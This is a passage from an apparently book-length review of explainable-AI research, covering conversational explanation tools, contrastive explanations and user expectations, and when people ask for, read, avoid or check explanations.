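TalkToModel relies much less on the language model. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) used one only to translate the user's question into a command, which ordinary software then runs. For example, a request for the three most important features for people older than thirty-five becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The first half selects the people and the second half ranks the features. Other commands edit values, find counterfactuals or look for patterns in the mistakes of the model being explained.

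To train the translator, the team wrote 687 templates with blanks for details such as feature names and numbers. For each new dataset, the software fills in the blanks to produce 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands. When the translator writes a command, the software blocks any word that would break the rules of the command language. Unlike MYCIN, which didn't keep track of earlier typed questions, the software has a command that looks up which people the last question was about, so a user can follow up with "What if they were twenty years older?"

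The command language can express 30 of 31 core questions from the question bank, but some of the answers aren't very helpful. If a lender asks why an applicant didn't get a low-risk rating, TalkToModel runs a feature attribution for the low-risk outcome. When there are only two outcomes, their probabilities add up to 100%, so the Shapley values are the same as those for the applicant's actual rating with the signs reversed, and they give the lender no new information.

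First, the translator can turn a question into the wrong command. Slack and colleagues tested it on questions that crowd workers had reworded. The best version produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of questions about credit, 66.4% about reoffending and 76.8% about diabetes. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 51% when a question needed a combination of commands that hadn't appeared in training.

These figures may make the system look worse than it is. An exact match is a strict test, and in the user study the system failed on only 6 of more than 1,000 typed messages, although participants were working from questions the researchers gave them. Today's language models would probably do better too. But because the software only allows valid commands, a misread question tends to produce a sensible answer to a different question instead of an error message. TalkToModel partly guards against this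 by repeating which people the answer is about, much as MYCIN printed its interpretation of WHY, so a user who reads the whole reply may notice the mistake.

The software can also pick a poor explainer. For "why" questions, TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. TalkToModel then slightly changes the features that each explanation ranks highest and keeps the explanation whose features move the prediction most. Slack and colleagues found that this procedure beat each single method on almost every test. But the tests also measured how much changing the top features moved the prediction, which somewhat favoured the procedure. TalkToModel can also choose SHAP for one applicant and LIME for the next. The two define importance differently, so a lender may not be able to compare the applicants' lists directly.

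The last risk is in the wording. TalkToModel fills in fixed templates, so its replies can sound stiff but can't include invented claims. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to word the answer as well as interpret the question. The researchers evaluated each stage separately, using models from 2024. The system's translations of questions scored 59% on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect content. The SHAP explanations scored 0.71 out of 1 for faithfulness to the diabetes model. But the final text scored only 25% for faithfulness to the results it was supposed to summarise.

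The faithfulness score of about 70% in the paper's abstract is for the SHAP explanations, not for the text that users read. Chari and colleagues describe the text as close to the explainers' results, but that is hard to reconcile with its score of 25%. Much of the accuracy in this system seems to have been lost after the explainer ran.

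## How can an interface find out what the user expected?

When Ellen used the Whyline's menu to ask why Pac hadn't shrunk, her choice revealed exactly what she had expected. A lender who clicks "why?" next to a 70% risk estimate gives the website much less information. The lender probably expected a different figure, but the click doesn't show which one.

The right answer depends on that figure. Suppose two lenders look at this applicant. One expected about 30%, close to the average for past borrowers, and needs to hear about the bad credit report. The other had already noticed the credit report and expected 75%, so they need to hear about the applicant's education, which lowered the estimate a little. The site's list of factors includes both answers, but it doesn't show either lender which one explains their surprise.

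### Facts and foils

A contrastive question asks why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the fact, and the alternative that someone has in mind the foil. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, and reported that most researchers on the subject think all "why" questions are contrastive, even when the person asking doesn't state the foil. The psychologist Denis Hilton, for example, argued that people explain the difference between the puzzling case and one where the event didn't happen, rather than the event itself.

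Miller uses the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. The person asking might also want to know why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Michael didn't open it.

Miller also imagines a program that identifies arthropods in photographs, using a simplified table of their features. If it labels one a beetle and the user expected a spider, the explanation is that it has six legs and spiders have eight. If the user expected a fly, which also has six legs, the explanation is that it has two eyes and flies in the table have five. Neither user needs a full account of what makes something a beetle. Lipton argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer for this reason. The foil also helps identify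 the part of the model that the user doesn't understand.

People can usually guess a foil from tone and context, but clicking a button conveys neither. An interface could treat "why 70%?" as "why 70% rather than anything else?", but Lipton showed that answering this would mean giving every cause. Some explainers instead use as the foil whichever alternative the model came closest to choosing. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) object that this alternative may have little to do with how a person thinks about the task.

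Contrastive explanations can be confused with counterfactual ones, which change the input. A contrastive explanation keeps the input fixed and states what favours one output over another. When there are only two possible outputs, the two kinds are hard to tell apart.

According to Miller's review, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think that a why-question doesn't always have a foil, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity, simply to learn how a fact fits into the world. They also point out that people may compare two different objects, or the same object at two times. For example, a lender might want to know why this applicant got 68% when the last one, with an equally bad credit report, got 20%. In the two-feature model from the previous section, the answer is that only this applicant borrows alone. If the last applicant had also borrowed alone but had a clean report, the answer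 would be the credit report. SHAP gave each feature 18 points, so its scores don't show which feature explains the difference in either case.

### Asking the user

The simplest approach is to let users state the foil, for instance in a box labelled "I expected…". This can work well when the alternatives fit in a menu. But people often leave the foil out because it seems obvious to them, and Miller notes that asking may not be feasible in some applications.

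Even an explicit foil may not show what the user has misunderstood. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that helps bake a birthday cake and then puts it out on the patio. If the owner asks why, the literal answer is that the cake has to stay cool, but the owner already knows that. They may have expected to find it in the fridge because they didn't realise it was too big to fit. Or they may know it doesn't fit but think a patio is the wrong place for a cake, or not know that it is cool outside today. The robot would need to give a different answer in each case. Similarly, a lender who types "30%" doesn't reveal whether they missed the bad credit report or saw it and thought it didn't matter.

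An interface can also ask for the user's own answer before showing the model's, so that the model's output can't influence the foil. But this adds work in every case, even when the user would have had no question, and when the two answers agree, there is nothing to contrast. Buçinca and colleagues also later confirmed that people tend to dislike getting an AI system's advice after they have decided.

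Another option is to ask users what prompted their question. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists ten triggers for wanting an explanation, including "What did it just do?", "What will it do next?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?". It pairs each trigger with a goal, so an interface could use the list to choose a suitable kind of answer. Only one trigger, "Why didn't it do z?", includes a foil, and the user still has to specify z. Several of the goals are feelings. For "What did it just do?", the goal is a "feeling of satisfaction" at having understood the decision, which an interface could produce without giving the user an accurate picture.

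Researchers often calculate how surprised a user is. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. Users rated the mood of their own writing from 1 to 7, then the mood they thought the E-meter had found in it. The difference between the two ratings was the expectation violation, the mismatch between what a user expected the system to do and what it did. A user who rated their text strongly negative (1) and thought the meter had rated it slightly negative (3) had a violation of 2.

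This is easy to calculate but leaves a lot out. A gap of 2 doesn't show whether the system was too positive or too negative, or what caused the disagreement. Users also gave both ratings after watching the meter, which may have changed their opinion of their own writing. In other tasks the user may be a poor judge. People know how they felt about an event in their own life, but a lender's guess about a stranger's finances could easily be worse than the model's.

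### Guessing from a model of the user

Users wouldn't have to say what they expect if the software had a model of them that could predict it. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) note in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that researchers have recommended such user models since at least the 1980s, and find it remarkable that most proposed systems still give everyone the same explanation.

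One early attempt used fixed rules about what readers expect. Sember and Zukerman (2013), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, a paper they wrote around 1989 that went online much later, wanted to explain programs that reason with probabilities. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of uncertain claims, with probabilities linking them. The belief in a hypothesis b is

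Belief(b) = α × λ(b) × π(b)

Here π is the causal support (how strongly the known causes predict b), and λ is the evidential support (how well b fits the observed effects). The factor α makes the beliefs in all the competing hypotheses add up to 1.

Sember and Zukerman assumed that if the causal support for a hypothesis goes up, the reader expects the belief in it to go up too. If the support falls or stays the same, the reader expects the belief to do likewise. In one of their examples, new information changes the causal support for three hypotheses, which could be three possible diagnoses:

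| Hypothesis | Causal support | Evidential support | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.452 → 0.429 |
| B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.543 → 0.568 |
| C | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.005 → 0.003 |

Support for A rises, so the reader should expect belief in A to rise too, but it falls. Because this result breaks the rule, the program gives a longer explanation. The evidence has almost ruled out C, which leaves A and B to compete. B's support grew by over 20% and A's by only 10%, so belief in A falls. If belief in A had risen, the program would have attributed the rise to the extra causal support and explained no further.

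These rules describe an imagined reader, whose expectations may differ from a real user's. Someone who already knew that A and B were the only serious candidates might have expected A to fall, and wouldn't need the explanation. Sember and Zukerman write that their explanations seemed to satisfy users with different levels of training in probability, but they give no data on this and say that the method needs extensive testing.

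A more personal approach is to compare the system's information with what this user probably knows. In automated planning, where software works out a sequence of actions towards a goal, researchers call this model reconciliation. The planner keeps an estimate of the user's model of the task and looks for a small set of corrections to that model that would make its plan seem sensible to the user. Spillner and colleagues propose a similar method for their robot, based on its memory of past conversations. If the owner has mentioned that the fridge is small, the robot can treat this as known and tell them about the temperature outside instead.

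Both methods need the system's knowledge to be stored as separate facts and rules, so that the system can work out which ones the user lacks. A planner or a household robot may have these, but the loan model's 100 decision trees don't contain statements that the lender might not know. The system's estimate of what the user knows can also be wrong, for example if the owner has forgotten about the fridge.

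### Predicting the likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues found a way to do this with learned models and tested it on many people. Participants read short descriptions of fictional characters and chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for each. One character, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who isn't very active, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

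The software scored each exercise on how well its intensity, benefits and setting suited the character. It had two sets of weights for these factors, one based on the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, and the other on the choices of ordinary people recruited online. When the simulated AI system was right, its recommendation came from the expert's weights. The ordinary people's weights produced the foil, the exercise other than the recommended one that untrained people were most likely to pick. For Natalie, the correct recommendation was Pilates and the foil was resistance training.

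The software then compared the two exercises factor by factor, using the expert's weights, and GPT-4 put the differences into words. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie because it may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility. The explanation left out intensity and setting, which an ordinary explanation would have covered.

The team analysed data from 628 people, each of whom did five tasks alone, 14 with one of five kinds of help, and then five more alone. These are the average scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five:

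| Help on the 14 middle tasks | Later score without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who got ordinary explanations, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their decisions were about as accurate while they had help. People whose own choice served as the foil did not clearly learn more than those who got ordinary explanations. They also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI system than people who saw the predicted foil.

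This is good evidence that contrastive explanations can teach people something, but it is less clear that they work by addressing what each person expected. If they did, the participant's own choice should have been the ideal foil, but it did no better than a guess based on the average person. People's choices also varied a lot, so the guess must often have been wrong. The predicted foil beat the random one by only six points, which is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). Part of the benefit may come from comparing two reasonable options in a few respects. Timing also complicates the comparison, because people who entered their own choice saw the explanation only after deciding.

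The experiment also measured how much people learned about exercise, and this didn't correlate with how competent they felt. It didn't test whether they could predict what the system would recommend, so it can't show that their mental models of the system improved.

### What surprised people do with an explanation

Measuring expectations also lets researchers see whether an explanation affects surprised users differently from satisfied ones, and Springer and Whittaker found that it does.

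The E-meter used a simple model that gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and combined the weights of those in the text. On a scale of 0 to 100, its ratings were off by about 16 points on average. Users wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a dial moved with the overall rating. In a second version, the program also coloured each word it recognised, from green for positive to red for negative, which showed users almost everything the model did.

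In the first study, with 12 students, half saw the colours only after they had finished writing and clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". One student had found the meter inaccurate and confusing. After seeing the colours, the student understood that it went word by word, and excused its mistake about a friend's arrest because "best friend" sounds positive. Another had assumed that the program counted positive and negative words and took a ratio, which was roughly right. The colours showed the model's workings faithfully, but they didn't match what this student expected, and the student began to doubt what the paper's title calls a "solid theory".

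The second study randomly assigned 41 people to one version or the other. Among the 23 who saw only the dial, the more the system violated people's expectations, the less accurate they thought it was, with a very strong correlation of −0.90. Among the 18 who also saw the colours, the correlation was −0.18, which could easily be chance.

Springer and Whittaker's regression predicts that seeing the colours made the system seem less accurate to people who agreed with the dial and more accurate to people who were badly surprised by it. On a 7-point scale of perceived accuracy, the predicted score for people who agreed with the dial is 7.0 without the colours and 5.6 with them. For people whose rating differed from the dial's by three points, it is 1.8 without the colours and 3.5 with them.

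The satisfied users had good reasons to be unsettled. One noticed that the program had treated "thrilled" as very positive in the sentence "I was not thrilled", and another disliked that it couldn't understand context. These are real flaws in a model that looks at single words, and users couldn't see them from the dial alone. The surprised users' reassurance is harder to justify. They were the best available judges of their own feelings, and the meter had got those feelings wrong. Knowing how the error happened may be a reason to forgive it, but it doesn't make the rating more accurate.

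Part of this pattern may come from how accuracy was measured. In *What Are You Hiding*, a shorter paper on the same 41 people, Springer and Whittaker (2018) note that the accuracy question covered the whole system, including the colours. People who saw the colours may have averaged their opinions of the dial and of dozens of individual words, some right and some wrong, which would push their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The sample was also small, and the ratings had no consequences.

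The shorter paper suggests that software should detect violated expectations as they happen and explain itself only then. Mueller and colleagues think it would be simpler to let users request explanations when they need them. Either way, explanations would mostly reach surprised people, the group that the colours made more forgiving, while satisfied people might never see the system's flaws. In their longer paper, Springer and Whittaker accept that designers need to expose false beliefs about a system, and that a doctor, for instance, may need a reason to question a prediction.

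### When the score is wrong

Participants in the E-meter studies gave their opinions of a system but didn't make decisions with it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm, then gave their own rating from 0 to 100%. Three of the scores were accurate, judging by the average ratings of six graduate students in a pilot study. The other three were 40 percentage points too low, so an applicant who deserved 60% got 20%.

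Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected the score. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards too. One chart showed an applicant's final grade strongly lowering the score and their English also lowering it, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. People were supposed to check the chart against the CV, notice the contradiction and reject the score.

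After each rating, participants said how much they agreed that the algorithm had returned a value they expected. On a 5-point scale, with 5 the most surprised, the average was 2.74 for accurate scores and 3.36 for inaccurate ones. The difference is clear but modest, considering how wrong the inaccurate scores were.

Hunsicker and colleagues then estimated how much of accuracy's effect on trust was due to this surprise. Accurate scores raised trust in the algorithm by 0.44 points on a 5-point scale. This effect disappeared once the analysis took surprise into account, as did the effect on how competent people thought the system was. Participants' own ratings ended up 12 points further from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, and surprise accounted for only about 5 of those points. Part of the remainder may be built into the measure, because anyone who judges an applicant from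 the CV will land further from a wrong score, surprised or not.

This analysis can't prove that people lose trust in a system because its outputs don't match their expectations, though that explanation makes sense. The researchers varied the accuracy of the scores but not how surprising they were. They measured surprise with a single question, asked at the same time as the one about trust, and someone who already distrusted the algorithm might well say that its score was unexpected. The researchers had also preregistered a model with perceived competence as the mediator, and replaced it with surprise while writing the paper.

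The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a 5-point scale), but didn't make the wrong scores any more surprising. They made little difference when the score was accurate. When it was wrong, people who saw a chart stayed closer to it than people who didn't, which goes against the charts' purpose. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the effect is small (a correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and moving away from the wrong scores).

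### Can surprise expose errors?

Participants in the hiring study noticed that something was off. On average, they ended up 27 points away from the wrong scores, when the right answer was 40 points away. But they seem to have noticed by reading the CVs, since participants without charts did better. The charts made the scores more convincing even though they contained mistakes that anyone could have checked. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was trustworthy. The study tested only one kind of chart, and everyone in the half with charts saw it whether they wanted to or not. Someone who asks for an explanation because a score looks wrong might read it more critically.

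A user's surprise also doesn't help catch mistakes that the user shares with the system. Buçinca and colleagues simulated a system that was right 71% of the time. When it was wrong, it recommended the exercise that untrained people were most likely to choose by mistake, so the bad advice would have looked right to many participants. On the tasks where the system was wrong, people without help chose correctly 29% of the time, and people with AI advice only 14%. None of the contrastive explanations reduced overreliance. Participants followed the wrong advice in 54% to 59% of cases whichever kind of explanation they saw, although some of them would have made the same choice unaided.

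The foil can make bad advice look better. When the system was wrong, the software used the second most likely human mistake as the foil, so participants saw a poor recommendation next to an even poorer alternative. Participants who entered their own choice first then saw an explanation of why the system's choice was better, even if their own was correct. In earlier studies, people followed wrong advice less often if they decided for themselves first. That benefit did not appear here, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed directly at someone's own answer is more persuasive.

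If a lender expected 30% and the model estimates 70%, the website can't determine from those two figures which is closer to the truth. A contrastive explanation of the kind Buçinca and colleagues tested would support the 70% either way. A lender who had overlooked the credit report would learn something from it, but if the model had misread the report, the explanation could persuade the lender to abandon a correct judgement. As an alternative, Buçinca and colleagues suggest pointing out what the person may have overlooked without recommending an answer, though they have not yet tested this.

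## When do people ask for an explanation, and what does asking cost them?

An explanation that addresses a lender's surprise doesn't help a lender who wasn't surprised and never clicked "why?". In 1999 the information systems researchers Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat reviewed work on explanations in systems like MYCIN and proposed that people look for an explanation when something seems wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need information to continue a task. They also expected people to use explanations less when reaching them takes more effort.

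Later studies mostly support this theory. But researchers have also found people who disagreed with a system and didn't ask why, and people who seem to have avoided an explanation because of what they might learn from it.

### Who asks

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied similar reasons for wanting an explanation, including settling a disagreement with the system, learning from it and checking it for bias. They interviewed 32 people without technical training, who selected and sorted cards showing different kinds of explanation for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. People can think of uses for an explanation, but interviews like these can't show how often they would bother to open one.

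Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill asked people what explanation they would want from a program that sorts texts into categories. Most wanted none when the output was what they expected. This fits the theory well, although people were imagining a situation rather than using the program.

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, recorded what students did when they could choose whether to ask for an explanation. The students used a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of rules. The program uses data on how students work with its tools to predict which of them aren't learning well, and gives those students hints, such as advice to press the Reset button less. Each hint came with a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?".

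Thirty students had the button and received at least one hint. Twenty-four of them used it, nearly always starting at the first or second hint, and on average they opened an explanation for three quarters of their hints. Eye-tracking measured how long they looked at the explanations, which averaged 38.5 seconds per hint but ranged from less than a second to well over two minutes. Students who enjoy effortful thinking, according to a personality test, looked longer.

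The other six never opened an explanation. Three said the hint was already clear enough, and two wanted to get on with the task without it. The last found the hint useless and "thought the explanation would be the same". This student disagreed with the system, which should have been a reason to ask, but ignoring the hint was easier.

Most AI systems probably get far fewer questions than this one. The researchers had shown the students how to open the explanations, and the students received only 2.6 hints on average, so they had little chance to tire of them. The program also told them they weren't learning well, which would make many people curious. Conati and colleagues cite a survey about everyday software, such as Google's search suggestions, in which only a few people wanted to know more about how it worked. Most already had a reasonable idea, and a bad search suggestion does them almost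 no harm.

It is also unclear whether the students gained much by asking. Those who opened explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful than a group without the button did, but the two groups learned about the same amount. Between tests, those who opened explanations made 49% of the maximum possible improvement, compared with 45% in the other group. The comparison left out the six students who never asked, so some of the extra trust may come from removing the people who liked the hints least.

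### Do people read the explanations they see?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had planned to compare formats of explanation and assumed that participants would read them. The 283 people in their analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first prediction, saw the AI system's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. Most participants also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had mattered most to the suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

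Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI system. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers concluded that it was too well hidden to measure whether people took the task seriously. The instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, where the system had agreed with every participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on.

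Across the whole study, people made their final choice in about half the time when the system agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people are less interested in an explanation when the suggestion doesn't surprise them. That is plausible, but the timings are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A quarter of the participants saw no explanations, and the analysis found no sign that the effect of agreement depended on the kind of explanation. Some of the time saved must therefore come from not having to reconsider the decision.

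People who took longer didn't make better final choices. They were right 75% of the time when they decided in under two seconds and 67% when they took more than 20 seconds. People probably spend longer on harder cases, so this doesn't show that reading made them worse. They also weren't very discerning when the system contradicted their first choice. They switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong.

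### Avoiding an explanation

Sometimes people skip an explanation because they suspect what is in it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI system as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the system's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research.

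The gap doesn't prove that people were avoiding anything, because they may simply have thought the prediction was more useful. The two percentages may also come from partly different groups, since Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the plan registered before the study, gave only about a quarter of participants a choice about the prediction.

Comparing bonus schemes provides better evidence. Some participants got a fixed bonus, and others got one only if the loan was repaid. Another summary, Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, which could help them earn it, but they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

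Participants avoided explanations most when Chan told them that these might involve the borrowers' race and gender. If an explanation showed that the system had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, which could cost them their bonus. Those who didn't look could follow the recommendation without knowing that it was discriminatory, which Chan calls wilful ignorance.

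To test whether people were just avoiding extra reading, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. People in all these versions had the same amount of reading to skip, so it is hard to attribute the avoidance to laziness.

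Other participants could pay a small amount to reduce a loan officer's bonus. According to Altiorem, the penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the risk estimate. So people seem to regard this kind of ignorance as a choice, at least in others.

Still, the repayment bonus changed the behaviour of only about one person in eleven, while more than half of participants skipped the explanation. Most who skipped it probably had more ordinary reasons, such as not expecting it to change their decision.

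That expectation can be wrong. In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and asked how much people would pay for an explanation. An AI system had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. The explanation would reveal whether this gap was the reason. After naming a price, participants learned for free that the borrower had not been fired and had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

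This should have made the explanation more valuable, but participants now offered 25.6% less for it. They could learn only from the explanation whether the gap was the reason for the label. If it was, the system had probably misjudged the borrower and they could discount its warning; otherwise, the warning still stood.

They may have felt that knowing about the certificate settled the matter, when they had learned from it only how to use the answer. Asking the same question twice could also explain part of the drop, as with the repeated ratings in the zipper and helicopter experiments. But when Chan took people through the reasoning step by step, they were willing to pay 23.7% more. Real lenders often have information about an applicant that a model lacks, so they may be underestimating explanations in the cases where their own knowledge would help.

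### Time, distraction and computing

Even someone who wants an explanation has to spend time on it. In the loan study by He and colleagues, each participant judged ten applications, with or without one of four interfaces for exploring explanations. The more conversational interfaces took much longer:

| Interface | Average time | Extra time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 minutes | – |
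| Dashboard with tabs | 34 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Scripted conversation that also discussed the user's own reasons | 45 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Scripted conversation | 52 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Free conversation with GPT-4 | 62 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

The last column shows the extra time divided by the ten applications. This slightly overstates the time added to each application, because it includes the time people spent learning to use the interface. The scripted conversations also made people view at least two explanations before they could stop, and a lender in a hurry would presumably stop sooner. Even so, four extra minutes on each of 200 applications a week would add more than 13 hours, and no group in the study made significantly more accurate decisions than the others.

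Explanations can also get in the way of the task. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people used two versions of the mood-rating E-meter, one with coloured words and one without. Before trying them, people expected the coloured version to be more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 over which version they would rather use again.

Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, and one of them would have minded less if they could have turned the colours off. That is a reason to show explanations only on request. But scores on a standard questionnaire about mental workload were the same for the two versions, so the colours may have been more annoying than tiring.

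Some people preferred the plainer version because they misunderstood how it worked. Nearly a quarter of those who chose it thought it considered the context of their writing, but both versions used the same model, which looked only at individual words. Without the colours, people had less evidence that this belief was wrong.

More detail can also make people doubt a system when they shouldn't. The E-meter treated the word "I" as slightly negative, which confused several users who thought it should be neutral. Springer and Whittaker cite earlier research linking frequent use of "I" to low mood, so the model was probably right. A user who asks about a rating and gets a list of 40 words may spend most of their time on one word that looks wrong.

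Generating an explanation also takes computation, such as the repeated calls to GPT-4 in He and colleagues' study. Users mostly experience this as waiting. Faster models should shorten the wait, but not the time it takes to read the answer.

### When is it worth checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's advice against the benefits. In their view, people who accept wrong advice may have decided, perhaps without noticing, that checking it wasn't worth the effort. Earlier researchers had often blamed overreliance on mental biases or too much trust.

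A simple inequality captures the idea. Let q be how likely a person thinks it is that the system is wrong, b how much a right answer is worth to them, and c the effort of checking, in the same units as b. If checking always turns a wrong answer into a right one, it is worthwhile when

q × b > c

There are two ways to check. The person can do the whole task themselves, with effort t, or use the explanation, with effort e. An explanation will change what they do only if

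e < q × b < t

In other words, checking has to be worthwhile with the explanation and not worthwhile without it.

Suppose someone is solving a maze with an AI system's help. A right answer is worth 50 cents to them, and they think the system has a 20% chance of being wrong, so checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. Solving a big maze alone would take 30 cents of effort, so without an explanation they accept the system's answer. If the system draws its route on the maze, following the line might take only 4 cents of effort, so they check. If it lists every turn in words, checking might take 25 cents of effort, so they accept the answer unchecked. A small maze might take 3 cents of effort to solve alone, so they would check the answer with or without an explanation.

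Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI system suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, the explanation showed a route that went through a wall. Participants had seen the system make mistakes during practice, but nobody told them how often it was right.

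The first study, with 340 people, compared small, medium and large mazes, with and without the system's route highlighted in red. As predicted, the highlighting reduced overreliance in the large mazes and made no difference in the small ones. It also made no clear difference in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help. They suggest those mazes weren't hard enough.

In the second study, 170 new people got written directions ("left, up, right"), and the researchers compared them with the people who had seen highlighting. The written directions led to more overreliance than the highlighting on both medium and large mazes. They did no better than giving no explanation, even though they contained the same information as the highlighting.

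The third study made mistakes easier to see. One group saw the red line stop where it hit a wall. Another saw it turn blue after the wall, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the true rate of accepting wrong answers may not be zero, but it was clearly low.

In the fourth study, 114 people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and relied less on wrong advice when the bonus was larger. But money can't be the only benefit of checking, because some people still checked in the first three studies, which paid no bonuses. They may have wanted to do the job properly or enjoyed the mazes.

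The fifth study tried to measure how much 76 people would give up for help. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that they could solve mazes alone for a set amount or accept less pay to get the system's help. They valued the help more on harder mazes, and valued a highlighted route more than written directions.

These studies give good evidence that people respond to effort and reward, but they don't show that the explanations most AI systems offer would have the same effect. A route through a maze is close to a proof, because anyone who follows it can see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A list of the factors behind a 70% risk estimate is quick to read but gives the reader no similar way to check the estimate. The lender could learn that the model relied on the credit report and still not know whether 70% was right.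 In the inequality, e is the effort of checking the answer with the explanation, which can be very large even when reading the explanation takes ten seconds. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that few existing methods make checking much easier than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some" that do.

The explanations also appeared without participants having to ask for them. Having to press a button adds a little to e, and people have to decide whether to press it before they know how useful the answer will be. Chan's second experiment suggests that they can get this badly wrong. Unlike the maze participants, Chan's loan officers also risked feeling obliged to give up money if they saw an explanation. Making explanations shorter or clearer doesn't reduce that kind of risk.

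### Showing a little at a time

Designers can at least make it easy to take a first look. Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure, an old principle in interface design that hides advanced features until someone wants them. They got the idea partly from a student who clicked a button to see the E-meter's coloured words and then tried to click it again. When asked what should come next, the student wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

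In their proposal, the E-meter would first show only the overall rating. One click would show a sentence explaining that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the user's words. Another click would highlight the few words that mattered most, and further clicks would show the remaining words, then details of the data and the model. For a program that predicts patients' risk of disease, they would save what-if editing for the end, when the user has shown they are willing to put in some work.

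This is much like typing WHY repeatedly in MYCIN. A person can stop after the first sentence if they are in a hurry, or keep going if they are curious. The design also addresses the complaint that the colours were distracting. Springer and Whittaker proposed it based on their studies but had not yet tested it.

Conati and colleagues' tutoring program worked in a similar way, and students quickly stopped reading further into its explanations. The first two pages, on why the student had received the hint and why the program had rated their learning as poor, accounted for about two thirds of all page views. No one opened the page furthest down, which explained how the program had calculated the hint's ranking. Only one student pressed the button to say they would have liked to know more.

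This is fine if the deepest pages contain only technicalities, but a simple first layer can also hide mistakes. Springer and Whittaker count this as a benefit, at least for new users, who they suggest may do better with feedback that hides possible errors and helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. But people may never get past that rough idea, because a user who is happy with the overall rating has no reason to click further. If designers know of a serious weakness, they should disclose it in the first layer, where people will see it without having to ask.

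### The errors nobody asks about

In the inequality, q is the person's own estimate of the chance of an error, which may be very different from the actual chance. A surprising answer raises q, and an expected one lowers it. If the person solving the maze thinks there is only a 1% chance that the system is wrong, checking is worth half a cent to them, and even following a red line is too much trouble. So people can be rational about when to ask and still miss most of a system's mistakes.

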